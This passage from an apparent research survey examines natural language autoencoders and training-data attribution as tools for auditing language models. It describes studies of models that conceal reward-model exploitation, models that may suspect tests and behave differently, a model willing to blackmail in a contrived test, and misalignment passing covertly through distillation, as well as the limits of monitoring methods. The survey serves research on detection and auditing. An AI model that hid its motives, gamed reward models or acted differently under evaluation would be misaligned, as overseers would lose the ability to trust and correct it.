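$AV$ is the verbalizer and $AR$ is the reconstructor. The activations come from a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the subject model, and are scaled to length 1.

The verbalizer would produce nonsense if training started from plain copies, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model reading each passage "must be 'thinking about'" at the cut. They then train the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Claude is given only the text, not the activation, so its summaries are guesses.

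After the warm start, the verbalizer trains with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and those that lead to better reconstructions become more likely. For example, if four descriptions have reconstruction errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. A penalty for drifting far from the style learned in the warm start keeps the verbalizer's output readable.

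The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. For example, if the average squared distance is 0.5 between activations and their mean, and 0.15 between reconstructions and the originals, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

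A high FVE would not show that the descriptions are informative to a human reader if the two models had learned a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Changing a rhyme by editing its description

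One experiment tested whether the descriptions reflect anything the subject model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and took the difference $\Delta$ between the two results. They then added it to the model's activation at the line break, with a strength $\alpha$:

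$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the output was odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Adding a direction that contains "mouse" might just make the model more likely to write the word. A second experiment made this explanation less likely. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a hidden instruction saying that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit had not mentioned odd numbers.

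Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading, in which the model responds to the added direction much as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the activation affects the choice, but the experiment can't show whether it is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

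### Looking for unspoken suspicion of a test

Safety tests are less informative if the model suspects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Models sometimes say that they suspect a test, but they may also suspect one without saying so. To look for unstated suspicion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, ran the NLA on the activations at those tokens, and had another model check the descriptions for signs that Opus suspected a test. They counted a response as showing suspicion if any of its 50 descriptions contained such signs.

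Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% on real conversations with users. It exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion.

The researchers had no way to check these rates against what the model really believed, so they tested whether the rates moved in the expected direction. Steering the model towards awareness of being tested raised the rates, and steering it away lowered them. Rewriting test prompts to look more like messages from real users lowered the rates or left them unchanged. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that merely tracks artificial-looking prompts would pass these tests too.

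The exact percentages mean little, because a response counts as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions is flagged, which magnifies small errors. If the checker wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of responses would count as aware by mistake. The method can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method detected less awareness than the model expressed openly, apparently because few of the 50 tokens came from the relevant part of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare tests.

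### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

The most practical test was an auditing game using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the study claimed that reward models give recipes with chocolate higher scores.

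An auditing agent questioned the model and tried to find the single cause behind its odd habits. With an NLA but no access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, according to Anthropic. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not reliably help, and yielded a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting reward models.

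NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data. They did not help when agents could search only the pretraining data, because searching for "reward model" turned up the invented study almost immediately. They also did not help agents find significantly more of the individual habits. Results also depended on the layer, since descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer included particular biases but not the reward models behind them.

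The result is harder to interpret because the verbalizer started as a copy of the deceptive model, so its parameters were also shaped by the documents about the study. It may have decoded the motive from the activation, or it may have decoded only "chocolate in a recipe" and filled in the rest from that training. An auditor may not care which, since either way the information came from the suspect model's training. But the difference matters for the claim that NLAs show what the model was thinking at that moment. Outside the game, Anthropic also found faulty training data through NLA descriptions of replies in the wrong language.

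### Training and running costs

An NLA takes far more computation to train than an oracle. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. That total doesn't include the warm start or the summaries written by Claude.

Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute, since it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider about 10,000 tokens the practical limit, and rule out monitoring a whole training run with an NLA.

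*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a natural language autoencoder trained on one model explains nearly as much of the variance in the activations of lightly fine-tuned versions as in the original's, so developers don't need to train a new autoencoder for each of these versions.

Researchers can also save work by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that the best length depends on what the researcher is looking for. In the secret-word game, the descriptions that mentioned the word came mostly from activations at the start of the model's reply, so any averaging made the word harder to find. In another test, the model invented a fact because a tool it needed was broken. Every activation in the invented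 passage was about equally likely to yield a description that hinted at the invention, so averaging helped until the stretch was longer than the passage.

### Confabulation

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For instance, the description of the line break in the rabbit couplet quotes "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is not in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations by having a model extract their checkable claims about the input text and judge whether the text supported them. The text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about a named person or thing, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most false claims were related to the text's subject. For example, given a text on Korean historical records, the NLA named a real Korean chronicle that the text didn't mention. The share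 of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

The researchers suggest reading NLA output in the following way:

- Look for themes and give little weight to single claims.
- Trust a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims were more often true.
- Check claims about the text against the text.
- Confirm anything important with a different method.

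These rules are based on claims about the text, because those are the only claims anyone can check. The main reason to use an NLA is to learn what the model believes or plans, and nobody knows how often claims about that are false.

### An NLA trained on false descriptions

The training objective doesn't measure whether a description is true. Suppose all activations come from texts about either dogs or cats, and the verbalizer writes "cats" for every dog text and "dogs" for every cat text. If the reconstructor has learned the same swap, reconstruction could be perfect even though every description is false. Further training wouldn't correct the swap, because true descriptions would earn no higher reward.

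A robustness test posted in August 2026 showed that something like this can happen. The researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 documents. For one NLA, they asked Claude to fill the warm-start descriptions with false statements related to the text. Another model then judged the claims in the finished NLAs' descriptions of new texts.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
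| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in reconstruction between the two NLAs but left almost all of the second one's claims false. It also made the ordinary NLA's descriptions less accurate. Any accuracy in an NLA's descriptions seems to come largely from the summaries in the warm start.

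More reassuringly, when the researchers had Claude end every description with a call to destroy Carthage in the same test, reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps. The sentence was always the same, so it took up space and gave the reconstructor no information. Training therefore removes useless statements, but not false statements that vary with the activation.

The false descriptions probably worked for two reasons. Claude nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly, even when told to make everything false, and that word carries much of the information. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which deals with the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also have followed patterns that the reconstructor could decode, such as swapping cats and dogs.

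This was a small experiment on an old 7-billion-parameter model, and even its ordinary NLA was much less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6. The Opus NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61, so comparing FVE between models doesn't show which NLA is more truthful either. Nobody has published the same test on a large model. The result shows that an NLA can have a high FVE without truthful descriptions, but it doesn't show how often a large NLA is wrong about the model's reasoning.

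### How much depends on each claim

Even if reconstruction can't guarantee a true description, it might still penalise individual false claims. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one publicly released NLA by checking which of two descriptions led to a reconstruction closer to the real activation. The activation's own description gave a closer reconstruction than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the original gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 percentage points), which is hard to distinguish from chance. The test also assumed that the original claims were true. Where the NLA had confabulated the claim, there was no reason to expect the original to give a closer reconstruction.

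In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced claims one at a time in descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstruction noticeably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, because the test can miss real dependence.

The post *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Its author trained an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Swapping all the names, numbers and quotations in its descriptions for others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. The reconstructor therefore relied on the specific claims, even though about 90% of them were false.

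The two results are compatible if the details in a description overlap. Changing one name may make little difference when five others point to the same subject, but changing all six removes the information. Leave-one-out tests have the same problem with duplicated training documents. The studies used different models and measures, so this is only a possible explanation.

### Does a description add anything to the text?

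A description can be true and still give a researcher no new information. If an NLA produces a description saying that a text is about Korean history, the researcher could have learned this more easily by reading the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026) examines whether such methods reveal anything that isn't available from the input. It tests two older methods, both on models with 8 billion parameters. Patchscopes uses an untrained verbalizer, and LIT trains one to answer questions, as activation oracles do.

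In a repeat of a standard benchmark, with questions such as which currency a country uses, LIT answered 64% correctly and Patchscopes 38%, both with Llama 3.1 8B. The same model also scored 64% when it read only the text and the question, without any activations. In a second test, another model reconstructed the original text from the activations, and an ordinary model answered the questions from the reconstruction. This did about as well as LIT on most of the questions. A good score on the benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a method reads anything in the activations beyond the input.

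A stricter test used biographies of invented people, with made-up countries, foods and games. Only the subject model was fine-tuned on these biographies, so a verbalizer had to read what the subject model had learned to answer questions about the people. Both methods scored zero. In the reversed setup, only the verbalizer had learned the facts. LIT's answers then matched the biographies 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, although a faithful verbalizer should have found none of these facts in the subject model's activations. Some of the matches may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

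These results don't directly apply to newer methods. The activation oracles trained by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues did recover secret words and biographical facts that existed only in a fine-tuned subject model, perhaps because the oracles' training was more varied.

There is also some evidence for NLAs. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to work out a blogger's age group, the period of a book and a writer's native language. With almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The NLA had brought out information that the model represented but couldn't report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone, so a stronger model could get the information without an NLA. The advantage of NLA descriptions may disappear when the model being studied is one of the strongest.

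Explaining why a model did something is harder. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected examples of unexpected behaviour from conversations and changed the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

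They then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The agent did no better with an activation oracle, an NLA or a labelled sparse autoencoder than with the conversation alone. This held for two subject models and for predictors from three companies. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The NLA's output described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. Unit labels have the same gap, since they can all be correct without explaining how the units work together.

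### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to reward true statements. The post about false names and numbers describes adding a reward term for the share of names and numbers in a description that appear in the original text. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. The check only looks for exact matches, so a verbalizer could score well by copying names from the text, which would make its descriptions more accurate but no more informative about the model.

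Bazzani and Mossing used a language model as the judge instead. When it penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer of these claims, mainly because they became vague. Using the judge only for the last 50 steps made claims substantially more accurate without making them vague, although the NLA became worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. Bazzani and Mossing also improved results on most of their tests by giving the verbalizer activations from several layers and from earlier tokens.

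The NLAs improved on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests over the first 100 training steps. After that, they got worse at describing how the model had solved a mathematics problem and at identifying the period of a book, even as reconstruction kept improving. Those details may be less useful for reconstructing the activation than others that compete for the same space.

Dingeto argues for changing the subject model itself, using a method called RECAP. Small linear predictors read the model's activations during training and try to recover chosen facts about the text. Their error becomes part of what the model minimises:

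$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting text, and $w$ sets the weight of the second term. The model learns to represent the chosen facts so that a linear probe (a small classifier that reads activations) can recover them. An auditor can then compare an NLA's statements with the probe's outputs.

In an artificial setting where Dingeto knew every fact, ordinary NLAs developed private codes in all five runs, using false words that only their own reconstructor could decode. With RECAP, the codes disappeared and new NLAs stated the chosen facts almost perfectly. Results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, where a new verbalizer stated the chosen facts correctly 44% to 46% of the time, compared with close to zero without RECAP. The probe was more reliable, scoring a true claim higher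 than a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP.

Nobody has tried RECAP on a model nearly as large as those companies deploy. It also protects only the facts that developers choose before training, but auditors use NLAs mainly to find things nobody thought to look for.

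## Tracing a behaviour to both its data and its internal features

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. Before Anthropic released the model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this with a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions. In one conversation, a user writing in English mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. Something other than the word "vodka" seems to have triggered the switch. The descriptions already mentioned Russian at tokens before the word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

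They then searched the descriptions for the names of languages in five conversations where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The descriptions kept mentioning the language of the eventual reply, starting well before the model wrote anything in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The descriptions also portrayed the user, on very little evidence, as someone whose first language was not English.

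This suggested a fault in the supervised fine-tuning data, in which some prompts had been translated into English but their responses had been left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to answer some English prompts in Russian, and to recognise those prompts by faint traces of Russian in their wording. The researchers later found training pairs that fitted this description.

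The champagne test shows that the word "vodka" was not necessary for the Russian reply. The evidence for the link to the training data is weaker, because it consists of the researchers finding data that matched their hypothesis. They report no influence scores for the faulty pairs and no retraining without them. Still, they described an odd and very specific kind of data before finding it, which is better evidence than reading through a dataset until something looks suspicious. Correcting the pairs and retraining would settle whether they caused the language switching, which should stop if they did.

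The describing model's own training may also have influenced the descriptions, as it may have in the auditing game. Anthropic usually starts its autoencoders from copies of Claude taken after supervised fine-tuning or early in reinforcement learning, so the copy used here could have learned from the same faulty pairs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a second case, in which Opus 4.6 sometimes repeatedly worked out the right answer to a mathematics problem, such as 24, but kept writing a wrong one, such as 48. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised problems with incorrect answers before they used the descriptions to investigate. They report that the descriptions helped them trace the behaviour to its origin in the training data.

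Tracing activations back to training data is easiest when the training was narrow. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on one subject biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can recover the subject. The faulty pairs in the Opus case were part of a much broader training set, so their traces were probably harder to separate from everything else the model had learned.

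### Attributing an internal direction

In the language-switching case, people made the connection between the activations and the data. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) builds that connection into the attribution formula. An ordinary influence function starts from the loss on one test answer, so it tends to find training examples that share the answer's wording. The loss on a flattering reply, for example, depends on much besides the flattery. Concept Influence replaces that loss with the strength of an internal direction that represents a trait such as flattery.

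Let $a(x)$ be the activations at one layer when the model reads a test input $x$, and let $v$ be the direction. It can come from a linear probe or be a feature of a sparse autoencoder. The strength of the trait is then $f_v(x) = v^\top a(x)$, and the score of a training example $z$ is

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

With the minus sign, a positive score means that the example strengthened the trait. Kowal and colleagues print the formula without it, which would reverse the ranking. The rest of the calculation is the same as for an ordinary influence function, including the EK-FAC approximation of the Hessian, so it takes just as long.

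The savings come from a series of approximations. Kowal and colleagues first replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. The score becomes

$$-v^\top J_x J_z^\top\, g_z$$

where $g_z$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations, and $J_x$ and $J_z$ record how the activations on the test input and the training example depend on the parameters. They then treat the product $J_x J_z^\top$ as the identity too, which leaves $-v^\top g_z$. The test input has now dropped out of the formula altogether.

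The vector $-g_z$ points towards activations that would make the training response more likely. A cheap stand-in for it is the difference between the activations for the training response $y$ and those for the response $y'$ that the model would have written itself:

$$v^\top\big[a(x_z, y) - a(x_z, y')\big]$$

Here $x_z$ is the prompt of the training example. $J_x J_z^\top$ need not be close to the identity, so only experiments can justify this shortcut.

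The last expression, called the projection difference, was already in use. In 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method based on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that seem to control character traits such as evil or sycophancy. According to Kowal and colleagues, the Anthropic team used the projection difference to identify fine-tuning data that would give a model a particular trait. Computing it requires only the current model and the proposed data, so a developer can screen a dataset before training, whereas an influence function is normally applied to a model that has already trained on the data.

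Leaving out the model's own response gives a simpler score, $v^\top a(x_z, y)$, which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter. It avoids generating a new response for every training prompt, but it can flag examples that would not change the model. Suppose one training response scores 3 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own response to the same prompt scores 2.5, while for a second prompt the scores are 2 and 0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher (3 against 2), but the projection difference ranks the second higher (2 against 0.5). The second example is more likely to change the model because it is further from what the model already does. Yang and colleagues scored whole datasets by how strongly they activated a sycophancy direction, so the same caution applies to their ranking.

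Kowal and colleagues timed each method on 1,000 training examples.

| Method | Time | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | about 1 |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 8.2 |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 20.4 |

At these rates, a million examples would take the vector filter about 16 hours and Concept Influence about two weeks.

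Kowal and colleagues compared the methods' accuracy on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data can make a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematics solutions with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and had another model rate its answers for evil or sycophancy from 0 to 100.

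Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the rating in every setting. For Qwen and the evil trait, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets, and the simpler scores, which need less compute, often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. The results for Llama and sycophancy were largely similar. The paper's abstract makes a more modest claim, that the new methods perform comparably to influence functions. On real post-training data, the simpler scores were competitive at filtering for safety and ran about 20 times faster.

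These tests involve retraining, and the ratings are based on the model's answers instead of the direction $v$, so the methods can't succeed just by lowering the activation they were built around. But half of each dataset was misaligned, a far higher share than a developer would expect in ordinary fine-tuning data, which makes bad examples much easier to find. The examples also differed in how much harm they did, so separating the two halves perfectly would not necessarily produce the best ranking.

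Concept Influence also depends on having the right direction. If a direction labelled "sycophancy" actually tracks politeness, the method will find the data that made the model polite. The top-ranked examples can help reveal such errors. If a feature is labelled "sycophantic praise" but the training examples that most strengthened it are restaurant reviews, the label is probably too narrow or wrong. The passages that activate a feature can't provide this check because they don't show what the model learned it from.

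Kowal and colleagues also use autoencoder features to group training examples by meaning, then attribute a behaviour to each group. This suits behaviour that depends on many interchangeable examples, each with little influence. Researchers don't have to guess the right groups in advance, but the quality of the features limits the quality of the results.

### When the examples are the model's own attempts

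In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at each problem, receives a reward for each, and trains on them. The next batch of attempts then comes from a slightly different model, so there is no fixed set of responses to attribute a behaviour to. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) deals with this by treating every attempt as a training example and scoring it just before the model trains on it.

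They use PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with 512 attempts in each round. The score of attempt $z_i$ is

$$s_i = \nabla L_{\text{PPO}}(z_i, \theta)^\top\, \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the loss that PPO assigns to the attempt and $L_{\text{val}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss on a validation set of worked solutions. This is TracIn reduced to a single step. A positive score means that training on the attempt should also make the model more likely to produce the validation solutions.

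Shu and colleagues drop every attempt with a negative score and weight each of the others by its score divided by the average positive score. If four attempts score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and −0.2, they drop the last one and give the others weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

The method beat ordinary PPO in most of the paper's tests, which covered five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of correct answers rose from 55.7% to 68.3%. Dropping half of the attempts at random gave worse results, so the scores are informative. However, part of the improvement may come from the validation solutions, which the method uses throughout training and ordinary PPO does not.

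An attempt's influence depends on when the model makes it. In one run on GSM8K, most attempts had positive scores during the first 100 steps, but negative scores later outnumbered positive ones. Shu and colleagues suggest that the model had by then learned most of what it could from its attempts. Training stops when no attempts with positive scores remain.

Other reinforcement learning algorithms are harder to handle. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) judges each attempt against the others at the same problem, using

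$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The two correct ones get $A = 1$ and the two wrong ones get $A = -1$. Without one of the correct attempts, the other one rises to about 1.41 and the wrong ones to about −0.71. Removing an attempt therefore changes how the model learns from the rest of the group, and the gradient of the removed attempt doesn't capture that. Shu and colleagues chose PPO partly for this reason.

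### Labels for influential attempts

To find out what the high-scoring attempts had in common, which a ranking of thousands of attempts does not show, Shu and colleagues embedded the responses from attempts by Qwen2.5-3B and trained a small sparse autoencoder on the embeddings. The autoencoder had 32 features, about five of which were active for any one response. GPT-5 labelled each feature from the 15 responses that activated it most strongly. Shu and colleagues then listed the five features that were active most often in the positive attempts and the five that were active most often in the negative ones.

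All five labels for the positive group describe step-by-step working, such as a solution that introduces an unknown, sets up an equation and solves it. Four of the five labels for the negative group describe mistakes, such as taking a percentage of the wrong quantity or repeatedly arriving at the answer 1. The fifth describes short calculations that end in a concise answer, and it doesn't mention any error.

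That last label suggests that the scores may partly depend on writing style. The validation solutions contain step-by-step reasoning, so an attempt could get a positive score just for having a similar layout.

In a separate analysis that supports this, Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o look for flawed reasoning in attempts that reached the right answer. In one, the model calculated the price of a drink as minus two dollars and then gave the correct answer, 2. Among mathematics attempts with correct answers, GPT-4o found flawed reasoning in 2% to 9% of those scored negatively and 1% to 4% of those scored positively across the five models.

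"Reasoning shortcuts" were a much larger category, making up 23% to 30% of the negative attempts and 11% to 19% of the positive ones. But many shortcuts contain no mistake. For example, one attempt got a negative score for correctly reasoning that if a pet shop has three dogs for every two cats, and it has 14 cats, it must have 21 dogs.

The labels therefore suggest an experiment that researchers would not think of from the scores alone. A researcher could take short, correct attempts with negative scores, write out their steps in full without changing the reasoning, and recompute the scores. If many turned positive, the method would be selecting partly for layout. A developer might still want that, since written steps are easier to check, but it would be wrong to describe the scores as a measure of sound reasoning.

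Shu and colleagues do not report testing the labels on attempts that GPT-5 had not seen. Influence scores would allow a stricter test than usual. If "takes a percentage of the wrong quantity" explains well why attempts get negative scores, new attempts that fit the label should also tend to score negatively. But the features describe whole responses, so even a label that passed this test would reveal little about the computation that produced those responses.

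### Traits inherited from a teacher model

Reading the influential examples helps only if the cause is visible in them. Developers often train a "student" model on answers written by a "teacher" model, a process called distillation, and the student can pick up traits that the answers don't show. In *Subliminal Learning*, a teacher that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This happened only when the teacher and student shared the same base model. A misaligned teacher could likewise pass on its misalignment through data that looked harmless.

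A similar effect occurs with realistic training data. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines three traits of a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. The post traces the date confusion and the blackmail largely to behaviour the model inherited from its teacher. Removing the training examples that showed an unwanted trait did surprisingly little to reduce that trait.

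Conmy reproduced the problem with open models in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*. One teacher was Gemma 3 27B, which often expresses negative emotion. Negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship could all pass from teacher to student, even after Conmy filtered out the answers that obviously displayed the trait.

Neither kind of explanation works well here. A researcher can attribute the student's preference for owls to particular sequences of numbers, but reading those sequences doesn't explain the preference, and an explainer would probably label them only as "numbers". The influence may also be spread across so many sequences that removing the few ranked highest would make little difference.

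The trait may be much simpler inside the model than in the data. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that in two open models, a single steering vector added to the activations accounts for the transfer. The teacher's instruction to prefer owls acts much like such a vector, and the student learns to imitate its effect. A researcher could therefore look for one direction in the student and try to label it, even though none of the teacher's answers mentions owls.

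In *GhostBusters*, posted in November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda try to identify an inherited trait and then remove it. They use datasets from earlier work on "phantom transfer", which include answers from a teacher with a planted trait and answers from a clean teacher. GradDiff, their unsupervised method for identifying the trait, needs no description of the trait in advance. It produces labelled features, and the labels pointed to the hidden trait.

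This is a stronger result for labels than a good score on activating passages, because the researchers knew the right answer and the labels had to recover it from innocuous-looking text. But the datasets make the task easier than it would be in practice. Someone who suspects that a real teacher has passed on an unwanted trait usually has no clean version of that teacher to compare it with, and can't look up the correct answer afterwards.

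For removal, Rosser and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which training documents to act on. These included MAGIC, which calculates each document's effect by working backwards through the training run, a language model that judges the documents, and random choice. MAGIC is in principle well suited to this problem because, unlike the language model, it does not need the trait to be visible in a document. Random choice is an essential control because acting on any part of a poisoned dataset may weaken the trait somewhat.

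MAGIC's scores are also less certain over long training runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) notes that the calculation overflows numerically over thousands of pretraining steps, and that even after it is stabilised, researchers still have to check the scores by removing data and retraining. Distillation by fine-tuning usually takes fewer steps, but a trait acquired in pretraining would be harder to trace with MAGIC.

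*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) takes the trait out of the model's update instead of choosing documents to remove. Its method, STIFLE, estimates the direction of the inherited trait from the fine-tuning gradients by suppressing whatever is inconsistent in them, again without knowing what the trait is. Moving the model far along that direction exaggerates the trait until the model mentions it in reply to unrelated prompts. This output serves as the label, so the method needs no separate explainer. If the estimated direction is accurate, a smaller adjustment of the right size removes the trait and leaves the skill the student was meant to learn almost unchanged.

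If exaggerating the direction changes nothing, the student has not picked up any trait of the kind the method assumes, though it could still have picked up one that breaks those assumptions.
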